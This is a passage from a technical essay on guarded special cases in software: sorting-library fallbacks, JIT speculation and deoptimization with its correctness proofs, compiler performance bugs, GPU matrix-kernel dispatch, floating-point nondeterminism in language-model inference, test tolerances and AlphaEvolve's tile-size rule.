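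| Python `list.sort` (stable) | Timsort with a newer merging rule, Powersort | Insertion sort | Not needed |
| Java, objects (stable) | Timsort | Insertion sort | Not needed |
| Java, `int` and `double` arrays | Quicksort with two pivots, or merging if the array has a few long runs | Insertion sort | Heapsort |
| Rust `sort_unstable` | ipnsort, a successor to pdqsort | Insertion sort or small networks | Heapsort |
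| Rust `sort` (stable) | driftsort, which combines quicksort with merging of runs | Insertion sort and small merges | Merge sort |

Rust used pdqsort for `sort_unstable` until 2024, when version 1.81 replaced the implementations of both its sorting functions. The current libc++ code handles equal elements the way pdqsort does, but still switches to heapsort based on recursion depth.

### Why these special cases cause so little dispute

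The guard in front of libc++'s three-element routine checks whether the length is exactly 3, just as the guard in Program 4 checks whether it is exactly 5,000. Both guards are narrow and both have a general sort behind them, so neither feature explains why the libc++ code is good engineering and Program 4 is a hack.

Unlike Program 4's guard, the three-element routine is right for every list of its length. It also runs often, even when nobody sorts a list of three. Suppose a plain quicksort with random pivots sorts a shuffled list of 5,000 different numbers and stops partitioning at ranges of fewer than 24 elements. On average it leaves about 400 short ranges, with around 17 of each length from 0 to 23. (For a list of n numbers, the expected number of ranges of each length is 2(n + 1)/(24 × 25).) Real libraries choose pivots more carefully, which changes the numbers somewhat, but one long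 sort still runs the short routines many times, so they save time on ordinary sorts. Program 4's guard affects only lists that arrive with exactly 5,000 elements.

This also makes faults easy to find. If the three-element routine lost a value, almost any test on a long shuffled list would expose it, even a random held-out test of the kind that misses Program 4's fault. The same tests also run the partitioning code.

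Heapsort is the exception, because Kutenin puts its share of production calls at 0.01% in the CppCon slides, so ordinary tests show little about whether it works as a fallback. Vaish's patch came with a benchmark that runs the sort on deliberately bad input. Heapsort also gets some ordinary use in libc++, which skips quicksort and the short routines and uses heapsort for the whole list when a program sorts a list during compilation.

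## Just-in-time compilers

Developers choose a sorting library's special cases in advance, but a just-in-time (JIT) compiler chooses its own while a program runs, based on the inputs the program has received so far. V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and HotSpot, the standard engine for Java, both work this way.

The gains can be large because in languages like JavaScript, the types of values are often unknown until the program runs. The expression `a + b` adds two numbers but joins its operands if either is a string, and other types have further rules. An interpreter, which carries out a program one instruction at a time, has to work out which rule applies at every addition. Flückiger and colleagues describe a short loop that shifts the elements of an array by one place. Each pass takes 210 machine instructions without optimization, but only 13 if the compiler can assume that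 the array holds integers.

### From observed types to specialized code

Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, describes a small JavaScript engine that does this in a fairly simple way:

1. The interpreter runs each function at first. Whenever it carries out an addition, it records whether the operands were integers, other numbers or something else.
2. After 200 calls to a function, or 200 passes through a loop, the engine compiles the function to machine code.
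3. The compiler consults the record for each operation. If an addition has only ever received integers, it emits an integer addition. If the record includes strings, it emits a call to a general routine.
4. It adds guards that check whether the current operands still match the record.

This is speculative optimization: the compiler has no proof that the next operands will be integers, only a record of earlier ones.

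The same applies to branches. If the interpreter never reached an instruction, the compiled code contains only an exit back to the interpreter at that point. When the program first takes that exit, the interpreter records the types, so the next compilation can specialize the branch too. Without the exit, a branch that was unused before compilation would call the slow general routine every time it ran. On a benchmark that finds prime numbers, adding these exits raised the speedup from 1.3 times to about 20 times.

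### Adding two small integers

Yi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs*, use this program to explain speculation in V8:

```javascript
function add(a, b) {
  return a + b;
}
for (let i = 0; i < 100000; i++) {
  add(i, i + 1);
}
console.log(add("Hello ", "world"));
```

During the loop, `add` receives only small integers. With the overflow check that Ebner describes, the compiled function amounts to this:

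```
if a is not a small integer: leave
if b is not a small integer: leave
sum = machine addition of a and b
if the addition overflowed: leave
return sum
```

"Leave" means returning to the interpreter. The type guards take very little time. In SafeJIT, every value is a 64-bit word whose top 16 bits show its type, so a guard only has to shift the word and compare it with a constant.

The type guards alone are not enough to guarantee a correct result. The largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it in 32-bit arithmetic gives −2,147,483,648. JavaScript requires 2,147,483,648, which the engine has to store in floating-point form. The overflow check catches this case. It runs after the fast path has computed the sum, but this is harmless because the program has not yet used the sum and the engine can discard it.

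| Call | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `add(2, 3)` | All guards hold | 5 |
| `add(2147483647, 1)` | Overflow check fails | 2147483648 |
| `add("Hello ", "world")` | First type guard fails | "Hello world" |
| `add(1, "2")` | Second type guard fails | "12" |

When the string arrives, the engine puts the interpreter in the state it would have had just before the addition, with `a` and `b` holding the two strings. The interpreter then applies the general rule and joins them. SafeJIT also discards the compiled function. The interpreter adds the new types to its record, so if the function becomes busy again, the next compiled version will allow for strings. After eight such failures (the default limit), SafeJIT leaves the function to the interpreter for good.

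Compilers try to avoid repeating guards. Once the code has checked that `i` is an integer to evaluate `i < n`, it can compute `i + 1` without checking `i` again. HotSpot can also drop the instruction that tests whether a reference to an object is null (refers to nothing). If the program follows a null reference, the operating system sends a signal, and HotSpot's handler for that signal returns the program to general code. This guard takes no time unless it fails. But removing guards is risky, because one wrongly removed check can produce a wrong answer or, in a browser, a security hole.

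### Inline caches

JavaScript objects can gain properties at any time, so to read a property, as in `p.x`, the engine in the general case has to search for `x` by name. Engines avoid most of these searches by giving each object a hidden class, or shape, which lists its properties and where they are stored. Objects that received the same properties in the same order share a shape.

An inline cache belongs to one place in the program that reads a property, such as `x`. It stores the shape of an object previously read there and the position of `x` in objects of that shape. The next time the code runs, it compares the new object's shape with the cached one. If they match, it loads the value directly from the cached position. If they differ, it does the full search and updates the cache. The cached position is a hint in Lampson's sense.

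A Smalltalk system had inline caches in 1984. The developers of Self, an experimental object-oriented language, later extended them to hold several shapes at once. Self also introduced the technique that lets a program leave compiled code in the middle of a function.

### Rebuilding the interpreter's state

Deoptimization means leaving specialized compiled code in mid-run, rebuilding the program state, and continuing in general code. Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar introduced it in Self in 1992 so that programmers could step through their own source code while the machine ran a heavily optimized version. HotSpot's developers then used the same mechanism to support speculation. For example, Java classes can replace methods they inherit, but HotSpot can assume that no class replaces a certain method and call that method directly. HotSpot puts the guard in the class loader, the part of the system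 that adds new classes, much as the HP-UX researchers put guards in the system calls that could break their assumptions.

The difficulty is that optimized code may no longer contain everything the general code needs. Flückiger and colleagues illustrate this with a function that computes the size of a vector, given here in simplified notation:

```
size(x), general version
  L1: el = 32
  L2: if x is nil, return 0
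      n = x[0]
      return n * el

size(x), fast version
      assume x is not nil,
        else go to L2 in the general version with el = 32, x = x
      n = x[0]
      return n * 32
```

The compiler has removed the variable `el` from the fast version because its value is always 32. The general code after L2 still uses `el`, so the `assume` instruction specifies how to recreate it. If `x` is nil, the program creates `el` and `x` with the listed values, jumps to L2 and returns 0.

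Deoptimization has to reconstruct more if the compiler has inlined `size`, meaning copied its code into the caller. The optimized code then uses a single stack frame (the record of a function's variables and where it should return) for both functions, while the general code needs one for each. Deoptimization has to create both frames, as if the general version of the caller had called the general version of `size`. The frame for `size` must return to the general version of the caller, because the caller's optimized code relied on the assumption that has just failed.

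### When leaving the fast code is invisible

Earlier compilers often treated these exits as an implementation detail. Flückiger and colleagues made them explicit by designing an intermediate language (the form in which a compiler holds a program while optimizing it) with an `assume` instruction like the one above. Each instruction lists the conditions to check, the place to go if one fails, and an expression for every variable needed there. A function can have several versions, and two things must be true of them:

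- **Version equivalence:** all versions of a function have the same observable behavior, meaning the same input and output.
- **Assumption transparency:** at every `assume`, leaving for the general version gives the same observable behavior as staying, even if all the conditions hold.

A program can satisfy the first requirement and violate the second. Suppose a function prints its argument `x`, and its fast version contains an `assume` whose condition is always true but whose directions for leaving the fast version set `x` to 42. The program never follows those directions, so it always prints the right value. But if the compiler later added a second condition to the `assume`, the program would print 42 whenever that condition failed.

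Transparency requires that leaving the fast code never change the program's output, even when the assumed conditions hold. The compiler can therefore safely add conditions to an existing `assume`, since an unnecessary condition only makes the program leave the fast code more often. Transparency is stricter than the fallback condition.

The proof uses weak bisimulation, which pairs states of one program with states of the other. Whenever either program takes a step from a paired state, the other can match it in zero or more steps with the same input and output, and the resulting states are also paired. If the starting states are paired, the programs are equivalent. At an `assume`, the proof pairs the state in the fast code with the state that deoptimization would create.

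### Three changes that preserve the output

Flückiger and colleagues proved some standard optimizations correct in this setting, including inlining. They also proved three that specifically concern deoptimization.

**Unrestricted deoptimization** moves an `assume` past the instruction that follows it without changing where it exits to. If the check fails, the program returns to a point before that instruction, and the general code runs it again. This is fine for a multiplication, but a print instruction would print twice. The instruction must therefore have no side effects and must not be a function call. It also must not change any variable that the `assume` uses, unless the compiler first saves a copy of the old value. The program must have no way to reach the instruction except through the `assume`. Moving the `assume` lets the compiler put a check inside the one branch that needs it,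 so the other branches don't trigger unnecessary exits.

**Predicate hoisting** copies a condition from one `assume` to an earlier one that the program always passes first. If nothing in between can make the condition false, the compiler deletes the later check. A condition that stays the same throughout a loop then needs checking only once, before the loop starts. Hoisting may make the program leave the optimized code early on a run that would never have reached the later check, but because of transparency the output is the same.

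**Assume composition** shortens a chain of exits. Suppose version 3 falls back to version 2 with `x = 1`, and the next instruction in version 2 is an `assume` that falls back to version 1 with `y = x`. The compiler can combine them into one `assume` that checks both sets of conditions and falls back directly to version 1 with `y = 1`. If only the first condition fails, the original program would have continued in version 2, while the new one continues in version 1. Transparency again makes the two outcomes equivalent. The compiler can then discard version 2 if nothing else uses it.

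These are proofs on paper about a model language, and they don't cover how a compiler produces machine code. V8's developers told Flückiger and colleagues that the reasoning would apply to their engine.

### Compilers with machine-checked proofs

Later researchers wrote such proofs in proof assistants, programs that check every step. Barrière, Blazy and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Speculation and Deoptimization in a JIT Compiler*, built a compiler called CoreJIT and proved its optimizations in the proof assistant Coq. One of their examples, again in simplified notation, is a function for which the profiler (the part that watches the program run) has seen only calls with z = 7 and x = 75:

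```
F(x, y, z), general version
      d = 1
  L1: if z = 7, return x*x + y*y + d
      otherwise, return x*y

F(x, y, z), fast version
      c = y*y
      assume z = 7 and x = 75,
        else go to L1 in the general version with x, y, z and d = 1
      return 5626 + c
```

The compiler computed 75 × 75 + 1 = 5,626 in advance. It also placed the check after the multiplication `y*y`, which is safe because that multiplication has no side effects.

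The proof doesn't cover the profiler or the heuristics that decide what to specialize. Even if the profiler were wrong and x were rarely 75, the program would still return the right answers. The CoreJIT proof stops before machine code, which an unverified compiler produces.

Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023), in *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, filled much of that gap by reusing CompCert, a C compiler that already had a correctness proof. They proved that their compiler can make a program do only what the original program could have done. This proof also leaves out the profiler, because the profiler's choices should affect only speed. It doesn't cover inserting speculation, which the input programs already contain, and users still have to trust the assembler and a small amount of C code.

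The proof of SafeJIT, from November 2026, shows that the program never crashes on any input, whatever types the interpreter has recorded. It covers the whole executable file, including type feedback, guards, inline caches and deoptimization. AI coding agents, guided by Ebner, wrote the engine and the proof in four weeks. The engine is about 6,500 lines of C, and the proof is 485,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean.

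That guarantee covers safety, but a safe engine can still compute wrong results. Ebner points out that if compiled code wrongly treats a value as an integer, it calculates with meaningless bits but still stores a valid integer, so the safety proof doesn't depend on which values are integers. An engine without type guards on integer addition could therefore satisfy the theorem and still return nonsense for `"Hello " + "world"`. SafeJIT relies on tests for correctness, comparing its output with that of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system built on V8.

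### What failed guesses cost

In the HP-UX example, going back to the general routine was cheap. A failed guess in a JIT compiler can be very expensive, because the engine has to rebuild the state, continue in slower code and perhaps compile the function again. Yi and colleagues give a simple condition for when speculation pays:

```
p × G > (1 − p) × D
```

Here p is the probability that the assumption holds, G is the time saved when it does, and D is the time lost when it doesn't. If the program saves 10 nanoseconds when the assumption holds and loses 10 microseconds when it doesn't, the assumption has to hold more than 99.9% of the time for the program to run faster overall.

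After a failure, the compiler usually produces more general code that handles every type seen so far. That code may never be as fast as the first version, even if the program goes back to using the original type.

*Deoptless* (Flückiger, Krynski and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid both drawbacks in a compiler for R, a language for statistics. When a guard fails, the system compiles the rest of the function for the current types. It stores this code, called a continuation, in a table and keeps the original fast version. The next time the guard fails, the system looks in the table for a continuation that fits the types at that point. Each function can have up to five continuations. If a guard inside a continuation fails, the system deoptimizes in the usual way.

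In one test, a function added up the columns of a 10-million-row table that alternated between integer and floating-point columns. Ordinary recompilation produced a single version of the function for both types. Deoptless produced separate code for each type, and the function ran 35 times as fast once performance had settled.

A broader test made one in every 10,000 guard checks fail at random, even though the assumption still held. Assumption transparency makes this a fair test, since leaving the fast code early must not change the output. Deoptless ran the benchmarks between 1 and 9.1 times as fast as ordinary deoptimization, with most speedups above 1.9. The researchers had to leave out one benchmark because it took over an hour with ordinary deoptimization, though it took less than five minutes with Deoptless.

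These results show what Deoptless can do when guesses fail often, which rarely happens in the usual benchmarks. Flückiger and colleagues say they could not measure how common the problem is in real programs. Their prototype also can't handle failures inside inlined functions. Because it compiles a continuation before the interpreter has seen the new type in the rest of the function, it has less information about that code. In one test, the continuation for a third type of data was slower than ordinary recompiled code.

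### Performance bugs in four compilers

To see what goes wrong in practice, Yi and colleagues examined 191 performance bugs in HotSpot and Graal, which compile Java, and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which compile JavaScript. (SpiderMonkey is the engine in Firefox.) These were bugs that users or developers reported from 2015 onward and that developers had fixed by the start of 2025. Adding up the counts for each language gives this breakdown:

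| Main cause | Java | JavaScript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization missed or badly applied | 44 | 23 | 67 |
| Speculation | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| Poor machine code | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Interaction with other parts of the system | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Very long compilation | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| All | 105 | 86 | 191 |

Speculation caused 29% of the bugs overall, including 45% of those in JavaScript and 15% of those in Java. The difference makes sense because Java programs declare their types, which leaves less for the compiler to speculate about.

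Some of these bugs are recompilation loops. In one HotSpot case, the compiler assumed a type check would succeed, the check failed, and the compiler produced new code with the same assumption. This continued until HotSpot reached its limit on recompiling the function. In another case, HotSpot started a counter at the wrong value, which made a busy loop look idle, so the compiler skipped an important optimization. The program ran about 35 times slower than it should have.

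Yi and colleagues also built a tool that generates small programs, runs each under two versions or settings of a compiler, and looks for suspicious differences in running time. It found 12 new bugs, 11 of which developers confirmed. One involved a Java method that multiplies two integers and raises an error if the result overflows. The test program squared every number from 0 to 4,999,999. Any number above 46,340 has a square too large for a 32-bit integer, so the fast path failed on 99% of the calls. HotSpot kept using the fast path and deoptimized each time it failed.

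Standard benchmark suites exposed only 47 of the 191 bugs in the study, while small programs written to test one feature exposed 93. A fixed benchmark suite can miss slow cases, just as a fixed set of tests can miss wrong answers.

### What learned guards add to the criterion

A JIT compiler bases its guards on the inputs from earlier calls, much as a programmer might base a branch on known test inputs. The fast version of F checks for x = 75 only because earlier calls had that value, and it stores part of the answer, as Program 2 does. So a guard can be based entirely on observed inputs and still be ordinary engineering.

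The language definition determines whether a JIT compiler's special case is correct, because it fixes the result of every operation. The recorded inputs only influence which cases the compiler makes fast. With graded code, the same tests can be both the source of the special case and the check on it. Suppose a JIT compiler runs a sorting program and every list of 5,000 elements so far has already been in order. The compiler may speculate that the next one will be too, but it has to check the order itself, whereas Program 4 checks only the length.

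The compiler also chooses its specializations again on each user's machine. If a developer's tests always call F with x = 75 and a customer always uses x = 80, the customer's copy can specialize for 80. Program 2 keeps its guard for `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]` wherever it runs. A JIT compiler would therefore usually do well on Cui and colleagues' check with equivalent data, after a short warm-up. But its gains depend on the pattern of the data. A benchmark with only integer columns would have measured the R function's best case and missed the slowdown on mixed tables.

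Assumption transparency is a form of the presence reading, and is especially useful here because the compiler keeps adding, moving and combining guards. But a correct interpreter can't make up for a missing guard. If V8 left out the overflow check, the compiled `add(2147483647, 1)` could return −2,147,483,648.

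## Numerical libraries that choose code by shape and type

Numerical libraries often contain many routines for one operation and choose among them on each call. The choice depends on the type of the data, as in a JIT compiler, and also on its shape, meaning the dimensions of the arrays. The main example here is matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the running time of AI models. A kernel is a small program that performs one numerical operation, often on a GPU.

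### Why dimensions and number formats affect speed

Suppose matrix A has M rows and K columns, and B has K rows and N columns. Their product has M × N elements, each a sum of K products. Every kernel computes these sums, but they divide up the work differently.

A GPU kernel cuts the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a multiprocessor, one of the GPU's separate processing units. In cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, typical tiles range from 64 × 64 to 256 × 128 elements, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. At each step along K, a 256 × 128 tile loads 256 values from A and 128 from B for 32,768 multiplications, or about 85 per value. A 64 × 64 tile performs only 32 per value. Large tiles therefore need less data for the same arithmetic, but there are fewer of them, which can leave multiprocessors idle.

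The number format matters because processors load memory in chunks. A 16-byte chunk holds eight 16-bit numbers but only two 64-bit numbers, and loading is fastest when each row starts at a chunk boundary. For 16-bit numbers, the dimensions should therefore be multiples of 8 (or 64 on NVIDIA's A100 GPU, which works best with larger chunks). Before version 11.0, cuBLAS could use Tensor Cores, special circuits for multiplying small blocks of matrices, only if 16-bit data met the multiple-of-8 rule. Version 11.0 dropped this restriction and ran two to four times as fast when K was not a multiple of 8.

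Knowing a dimension before the program runs also helps. If a sum of products always has four terms, the compiler can unroll the loop, replacing it with four multiplications and three additions. The program then has no loop counter to update, and it can keep intermediate results in registers, the small amount of storage inside the processor. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler with a special case for short sums. It loads all the terms at once and keeps them in registers or other fast memory, but uses a loop for longer sums.

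### One multiplication in three shapes

The code that picks a kernel is called a dispatcher. The one below is for the A100, which has 108 multiprocessors, and is far simpler than the one in cuBLAS. `tiles(h, w)` is the number of h × w tiles needed to cover the result.

```python
def matmul(A, B):
    if tiles(256, 128) >= 108:
        return kernel_256x128(A, B)
    if tiles(64, 64) >= 108:
        return kernel_64x64(A, B)
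    return kernel_64x64_split(A, B)   # splits each sum into four parts
```

| | Large square | Tall and thin | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of result | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,048 × 16 | 4,097 × 4,097 |
| Terms in each sum (K) | 4,096 | 8,192 | 4,097 |
| Tiles of 256 × 128 | 512 | 8 | 561 |
| Tiles of 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 32 | 4,225 |
| Kernel chosen | 256 × 128 | 64 × 64, split sums | 256 × 128 |
| Share of tile area in use | 100% | 25% | 91% |

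The large square divides into enough of the biggest tiles to keep the GPU busy. If each multiprocessor handles one tile at a time, the GPU finishes the 512 tiles in five rounds, and some multiprocessors are idle only in the last round.

For the thin result, large tiles would leave 100 of the 108 multiprocessors idle. Even small tiles would leave 76 idle, so the third kernel splits each sum of 8,192 products into four parts of 2,048. This makes 128 pieces of work, and the kernel adds the four partial sums at the end. Three quarters of each tile is still empty, but that matters less because memory is the bottleneck. With 16-bit numbers, the thin multiplication does about 16 operations for each byte it moves, compared with 1,365 for the square. NVIDIA estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit on its older V100 GPU at about 139 operations per byte.

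The uneven case has only 0.05% more results than the square but needs a sixth round of tiles, so it should take about 20% longer. Its rows are also 8,194 bytes long, so most of them don't start at a chunk boundary. NVIDIA measured a more extreme case, where widening the result from 1,536 to 1,544 columns raised the number of tiles from 108 to 117. The time roughly doubled because the last nine tiles needed a separate round.

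In the uneven case, the last row of tiles contains one row of real data and 255 rows that don't exist. A general kernel masks these positions, which means it checks each position and skips any load or store outside the matrix. If all three kernels do this, they work for every shape, and all the dispatcher's guards are speed-only. A kernel without masks could be slightly faster, but its guard would have to check that the tile dimensions divide M and N exactly, and a mistake in that check could corrupt the result.

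### Built-in rules and searches

cuBLAS chooses kernels with a statistical model that NVIDIA trained on timings of many shapes and number formats. In one large set of problems, its choices reached 93% of the best available speed on average, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing Grouped GEMM APIs in cuBLAS and More Performance Updates*. There are always some shapes for which the model misses the best kernel, even when the library contains it. Users who care about a particular shape can ask cuBLAS for a list of candidates and time them.

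Other libraries make timing part of their normal operation. When someone installs ATLAS, a linear algebra library from the late 1990s, it times different combinations of block size and amount of unrolling on that machine and keeps the fastest. FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms (which break a signal into frequencies), can time several plans when a program first requests a transform of a given size. For example, a transform of 1,000 numbers can be split into 10 groups of 100 or 8 groups of 125. The program then reuses the fastest plan for other data of the same size. FFTW can also estimate a good plan without timing anything.

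Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, has a similar feature called autotuning. The programmer lists some tile sizes and other settings, and Triton times them for each new shape. *FlashInfer-Bench*, by Xing, Zhai and colleagues, describes an AI-written Triton kernel that searched 22 configurations on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. It ran about 5% faster on average than PyTorch's standard multiplication, which calls cuBLAS. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gain from the search.

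A search saves time overall only if the program uses the same shape often enough. Suppose the default kernel takes 1 millisecond and the best one takes 0.93. Timing 20 candidates ten times each takes around 200 milliseconds, so the program needs nearly 3,000 calls to recover the time. The search time is negligible for a model that performs the same multiplication millions of times, but a built-in rule is usually better for a program whose shapes keep changing.

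### Compiling for the shapes that arrive

PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, can instead compile new code for the shapes it encounters. The function below, adapted from an example by Ansel and colleagues, joins two lists of numbers and treats long results differently from short ones:

```python
def f(x, y):
    z = torch.cat([x, y])      # join x and y
    if z.size(0) > 10:
        return z * 2
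    return z + 2
```

PyTorch compiles only the branch that the current input takes and adds guards for the facts it relied on. With the default settings, four calls would go like this:

| Lengths of x and y | What happens | Guard on the code that runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | First compilation, with fixed lengths | Lengths are exactly 4 and 8 |
| 6 and 9 | Guard fails, so PyTorch recompiles with variable lengths | Total is more than 10, neither length is 0 or 1 |
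| 20 and 30 | Guard holds, so PyTorch reuses the second version | Same as above |
| 2 and 3 | Guards fail, so PyTorch compiles the other branch | Total is at most 10, neither length is 0 or 1 |

Lengths of 0 and 1 get their own versions because PyTorch has special rules for them. For example, it can stretch an array of length 1 to match a longer one.

Unlike V8, PyTorch can't leave compiled code halfway through when an assumption fails, so it has to check every guard before the code starts, when z doesn't exist yet. The compiler therefore expresses the length of z as the sum of the lengths of the inputs, x and y. This requires a rule for each operation that gives the size of its output without computing the output. When Ansel and colleagues wrote their paper, PyTorch had such rules for 2,657 of its 3,028 operations. If a branch depends on the numbers inside an array, and not just its size,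 PyTorch splits the function and runs the branch as ordinary Python.

By default, PyTorch stops recompiling a function after eight versions, according to PyTorch's *Dealing with Recompilations* (2025). New cases then run in the ordinary uncompiled mode, while old versions remain available for inputs that satisfy their guards. Storing a step counter in a model can trigger this limit, because PyTorch treats the counter as a constant and guards its exact value, so the guard fails on every call.

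Ansel and colleagues tested the compiler on more than 180 models with an A100 GPU. With it, trained models ran 2.27 times as fast and training was 1.41 times as fast (geometric means). Much of the speedup comes from combining several operations into one kernel, so these figures don't measure the effect of shape specialization alone. The timings leave out warm-up runs, so a program that keeps recompiling would gain less. Capturing the program and checking its guards added about 5% to the running time of trained models and 1% to training time.

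An older PyTorch tool, `torch.jit.trace`, shows why the guards are necessary. It runs a function once on an example input and records the operations, but not the conditions that led to them. Ansel and colleagues give a function that adds 1 to an array if more than one element is nonzero, and otherwise subtracts 1. If the example input is `[0, 0]`, the recording contains only the subtraction. Given `[1, 1]`, the recorded program then returns `[0, 0]` instead of `[2, 2]`, because it never calls the original function, which is still correct.

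### When another kernel gives another answer

The kernels in the worked example are all correct for every shape, but they may not return exactly the same numbers. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The kernel that splits its sums adds in a different order from the other two, so its result may differ from theirs.

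This visibly affects language models. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size sets one dimension of the matrices, so a user's request might go through the thin kernel when the server is quiet and the large-tile kernel when it is busy. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) identifies this as the main reason language models give varying answers even when set to always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of one). The kernels that run a language model usually add in a fixed order for a given batch, so repeating the entire batch gives identical results. Many people had thought the answers varied because GPU processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

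The researchers asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with this setting. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

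They fixed this by making the kernels batch-invariant, so that the order of addition for one request no longer depended on the other requests in the batch. For matrix multiplication, they used one kernel configuration for all shapes. For attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, they fixed the size of each part of a sum instead of the number of parts. A sum over 1,000 positions, for example, always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

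Giving up the special cases made the system slower. The matrix kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, and the gap was larger on very small batches. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, total time rose from 26 seconds to 42, although much of the increase came from attention code that the researchers had not fully optimized. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, building on this work, that has since been added to SGLang, a popular program for serving language models.

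Small differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another updates the model, and their kernels may round differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers left this mismatch uncorrected. Training went smoothly when they either added a statistical correction or made both programs produce exactly the same numbers.

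A guard meant to affect only speed can change the output, much as the cutoff in `std::sort` can change the order of equal elements. All the kernels are correct if the specification allows normal rounding error, but the choice of kernel matters if the specification requires identical bits every time. Most libraries don't promise that by default. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* describes optional modes in the company's math library that guarantee identical bits under certain conditions.

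Some numerical guards do protect accuracy. Recent versions of cuBLAS can multiply 64-bit floating-point matrices by converting them into several matrices of 8-bit integers, which the GPU multiplies much faster. Numbers that vary widely in size need more integer matrices, and the work grows with the square of the number of matrices. By default, the library calculates how much precision is needed to match ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, and uses the ordinary method if that is too high. Users can skip this check by fixing the precision themselves, but they lose the accuracy guarantee, according to NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026). The library also uses the ordinary method if it can't get enough working memory, so the same multiplication may give slightly different results depending on how much memory is free. NVIDIA tells users who need reproducible results to reserve the memory in advance.

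### Setting a tolerance

Because correct kernels may disagree slightly, tests usually allow some error. Xing and colleagues accept an output y if every element satisfies

```
|y − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|
```

If the relative and absolute tolerances are both 0.01, the test allows an error of 1.01 when the right answer is 100, and 0.01 when it is 0. Without the absolute tolerance, a kernel would have to return exactly 0 to pass whenever the right answer was 0, even if it computed the result by adding large positive and negative numbers that cancel out.

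When large positive and negative terms cancel, harmless rounding differences can look serious. In another demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, multiplying one row of a matrix alone and multiplying it as part of the whole matrix gave results that differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products whose absolute values add up to about two billion, so the difference was less than one part in a million of that total. A good tolerance therefore depends on the number format, the size of the numbers being added, and how many there are.

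For very low-precision formats, Xing and colleagues relax the rule so that only a set share of the elements, such as 95%, has to pass. This allows for occasional large rounding errors, but it can also hide a faulty special case. A kernel that got the entire last row and column of the 4,097 × 4,097 result wrong would have errors in only 0.05% of the elements. Such a fault is plausible at the edges, because the few numerical errors that Xing and colleagues found in AI-written kernels came mainly from incorrect padding (the handling of leftover space in tiles) on large shapes.

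Thinking Machines Lab warns against simply raising the tolerance when a test fails. A looser tolerance will accept differences caused by adding numbers in another order, but it will also accept some real mistakes.

### AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and automated evaluations to select the best versions. In 2025, DeepMind used it to improve the rule that chooses tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train its Gemini models. Before that, engineers wrote such rules by hand or ran a new search whenever the shapes changed. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that would take any shape and return a good tile size.

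AlphaEvolve's search scored each rule by the kernel's actual running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. DeepMind automatically collected realistic shapes from people using the kernel, gave half to AlphaEvolve for the search, and held out the other half for testing.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule written by experts and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That average covers all the kernels, so it doesn't show how large the gain was on the held-out half. The saving in training time is good evidence that the rule helps in real use. But the held-out shapes came from the same users as the others, so they are weaker evidence of how the rule would perform on a future model with very different dimensions.

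AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, not the multiplication itself. If the rule had overfitted to the shapes in the search, the kernel would have been slow on other shapes but still correct, apart from possible differences in rounding. A search that can rewrite the whole kernel could overfit and produce one that gives wrong results on other shapes.

### Where the shapes come from

A language model's internal dimensions are fixed when its developers design it, but the number of tokens varies from batch to batch. Xing and colleagues therefore define tasks such as multiplication with N = 4,096 and K = 4,096 and leave M open. They collected more than 2,400 test cases by running several models on real user prompts.

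Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, took 440 shapes from Alibaba's production systems. They kept the model dimensions exact and grouped similar token counts. They weighted each operation by its share of GPU time, because the number of shapes is a poor guide to importance. One normalization operation accounted for only 2.5% of the weight despite having 56 shapes, while the main attention operation accounted for 36% with 25 shapes.

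| System | Source of the shapes | What happens to a new shape |
|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | Problems that NVIDIA timed in advance | The model predicts a good kernel |
| FFTW | Sizes the program requests | The planner makes a new plan |
| Triton autotuning | Shapes in the user's calls | Triton times the candidates again |
| PyTorch 2 | Shapes in the user's calls | PyTorch recompiles, or runs uncompiled code after the limit |
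| FlashInfer-Bench | Recorded use of language models | The dispatcher calls the original routine |
| AlphaEvolve's rule | Shapes collected from users | The rule computes a tile size |

The FlashInfer-Bench dispatcher looks up the shape in a table of tested kernels and calls the fastest one. Xing and colleagues measured how much time this lookup adds by having the dispatcher always choose the kernel that the system already used. Total response time rose by less than 1%, from 461 to 463 milliseconds for single requests.

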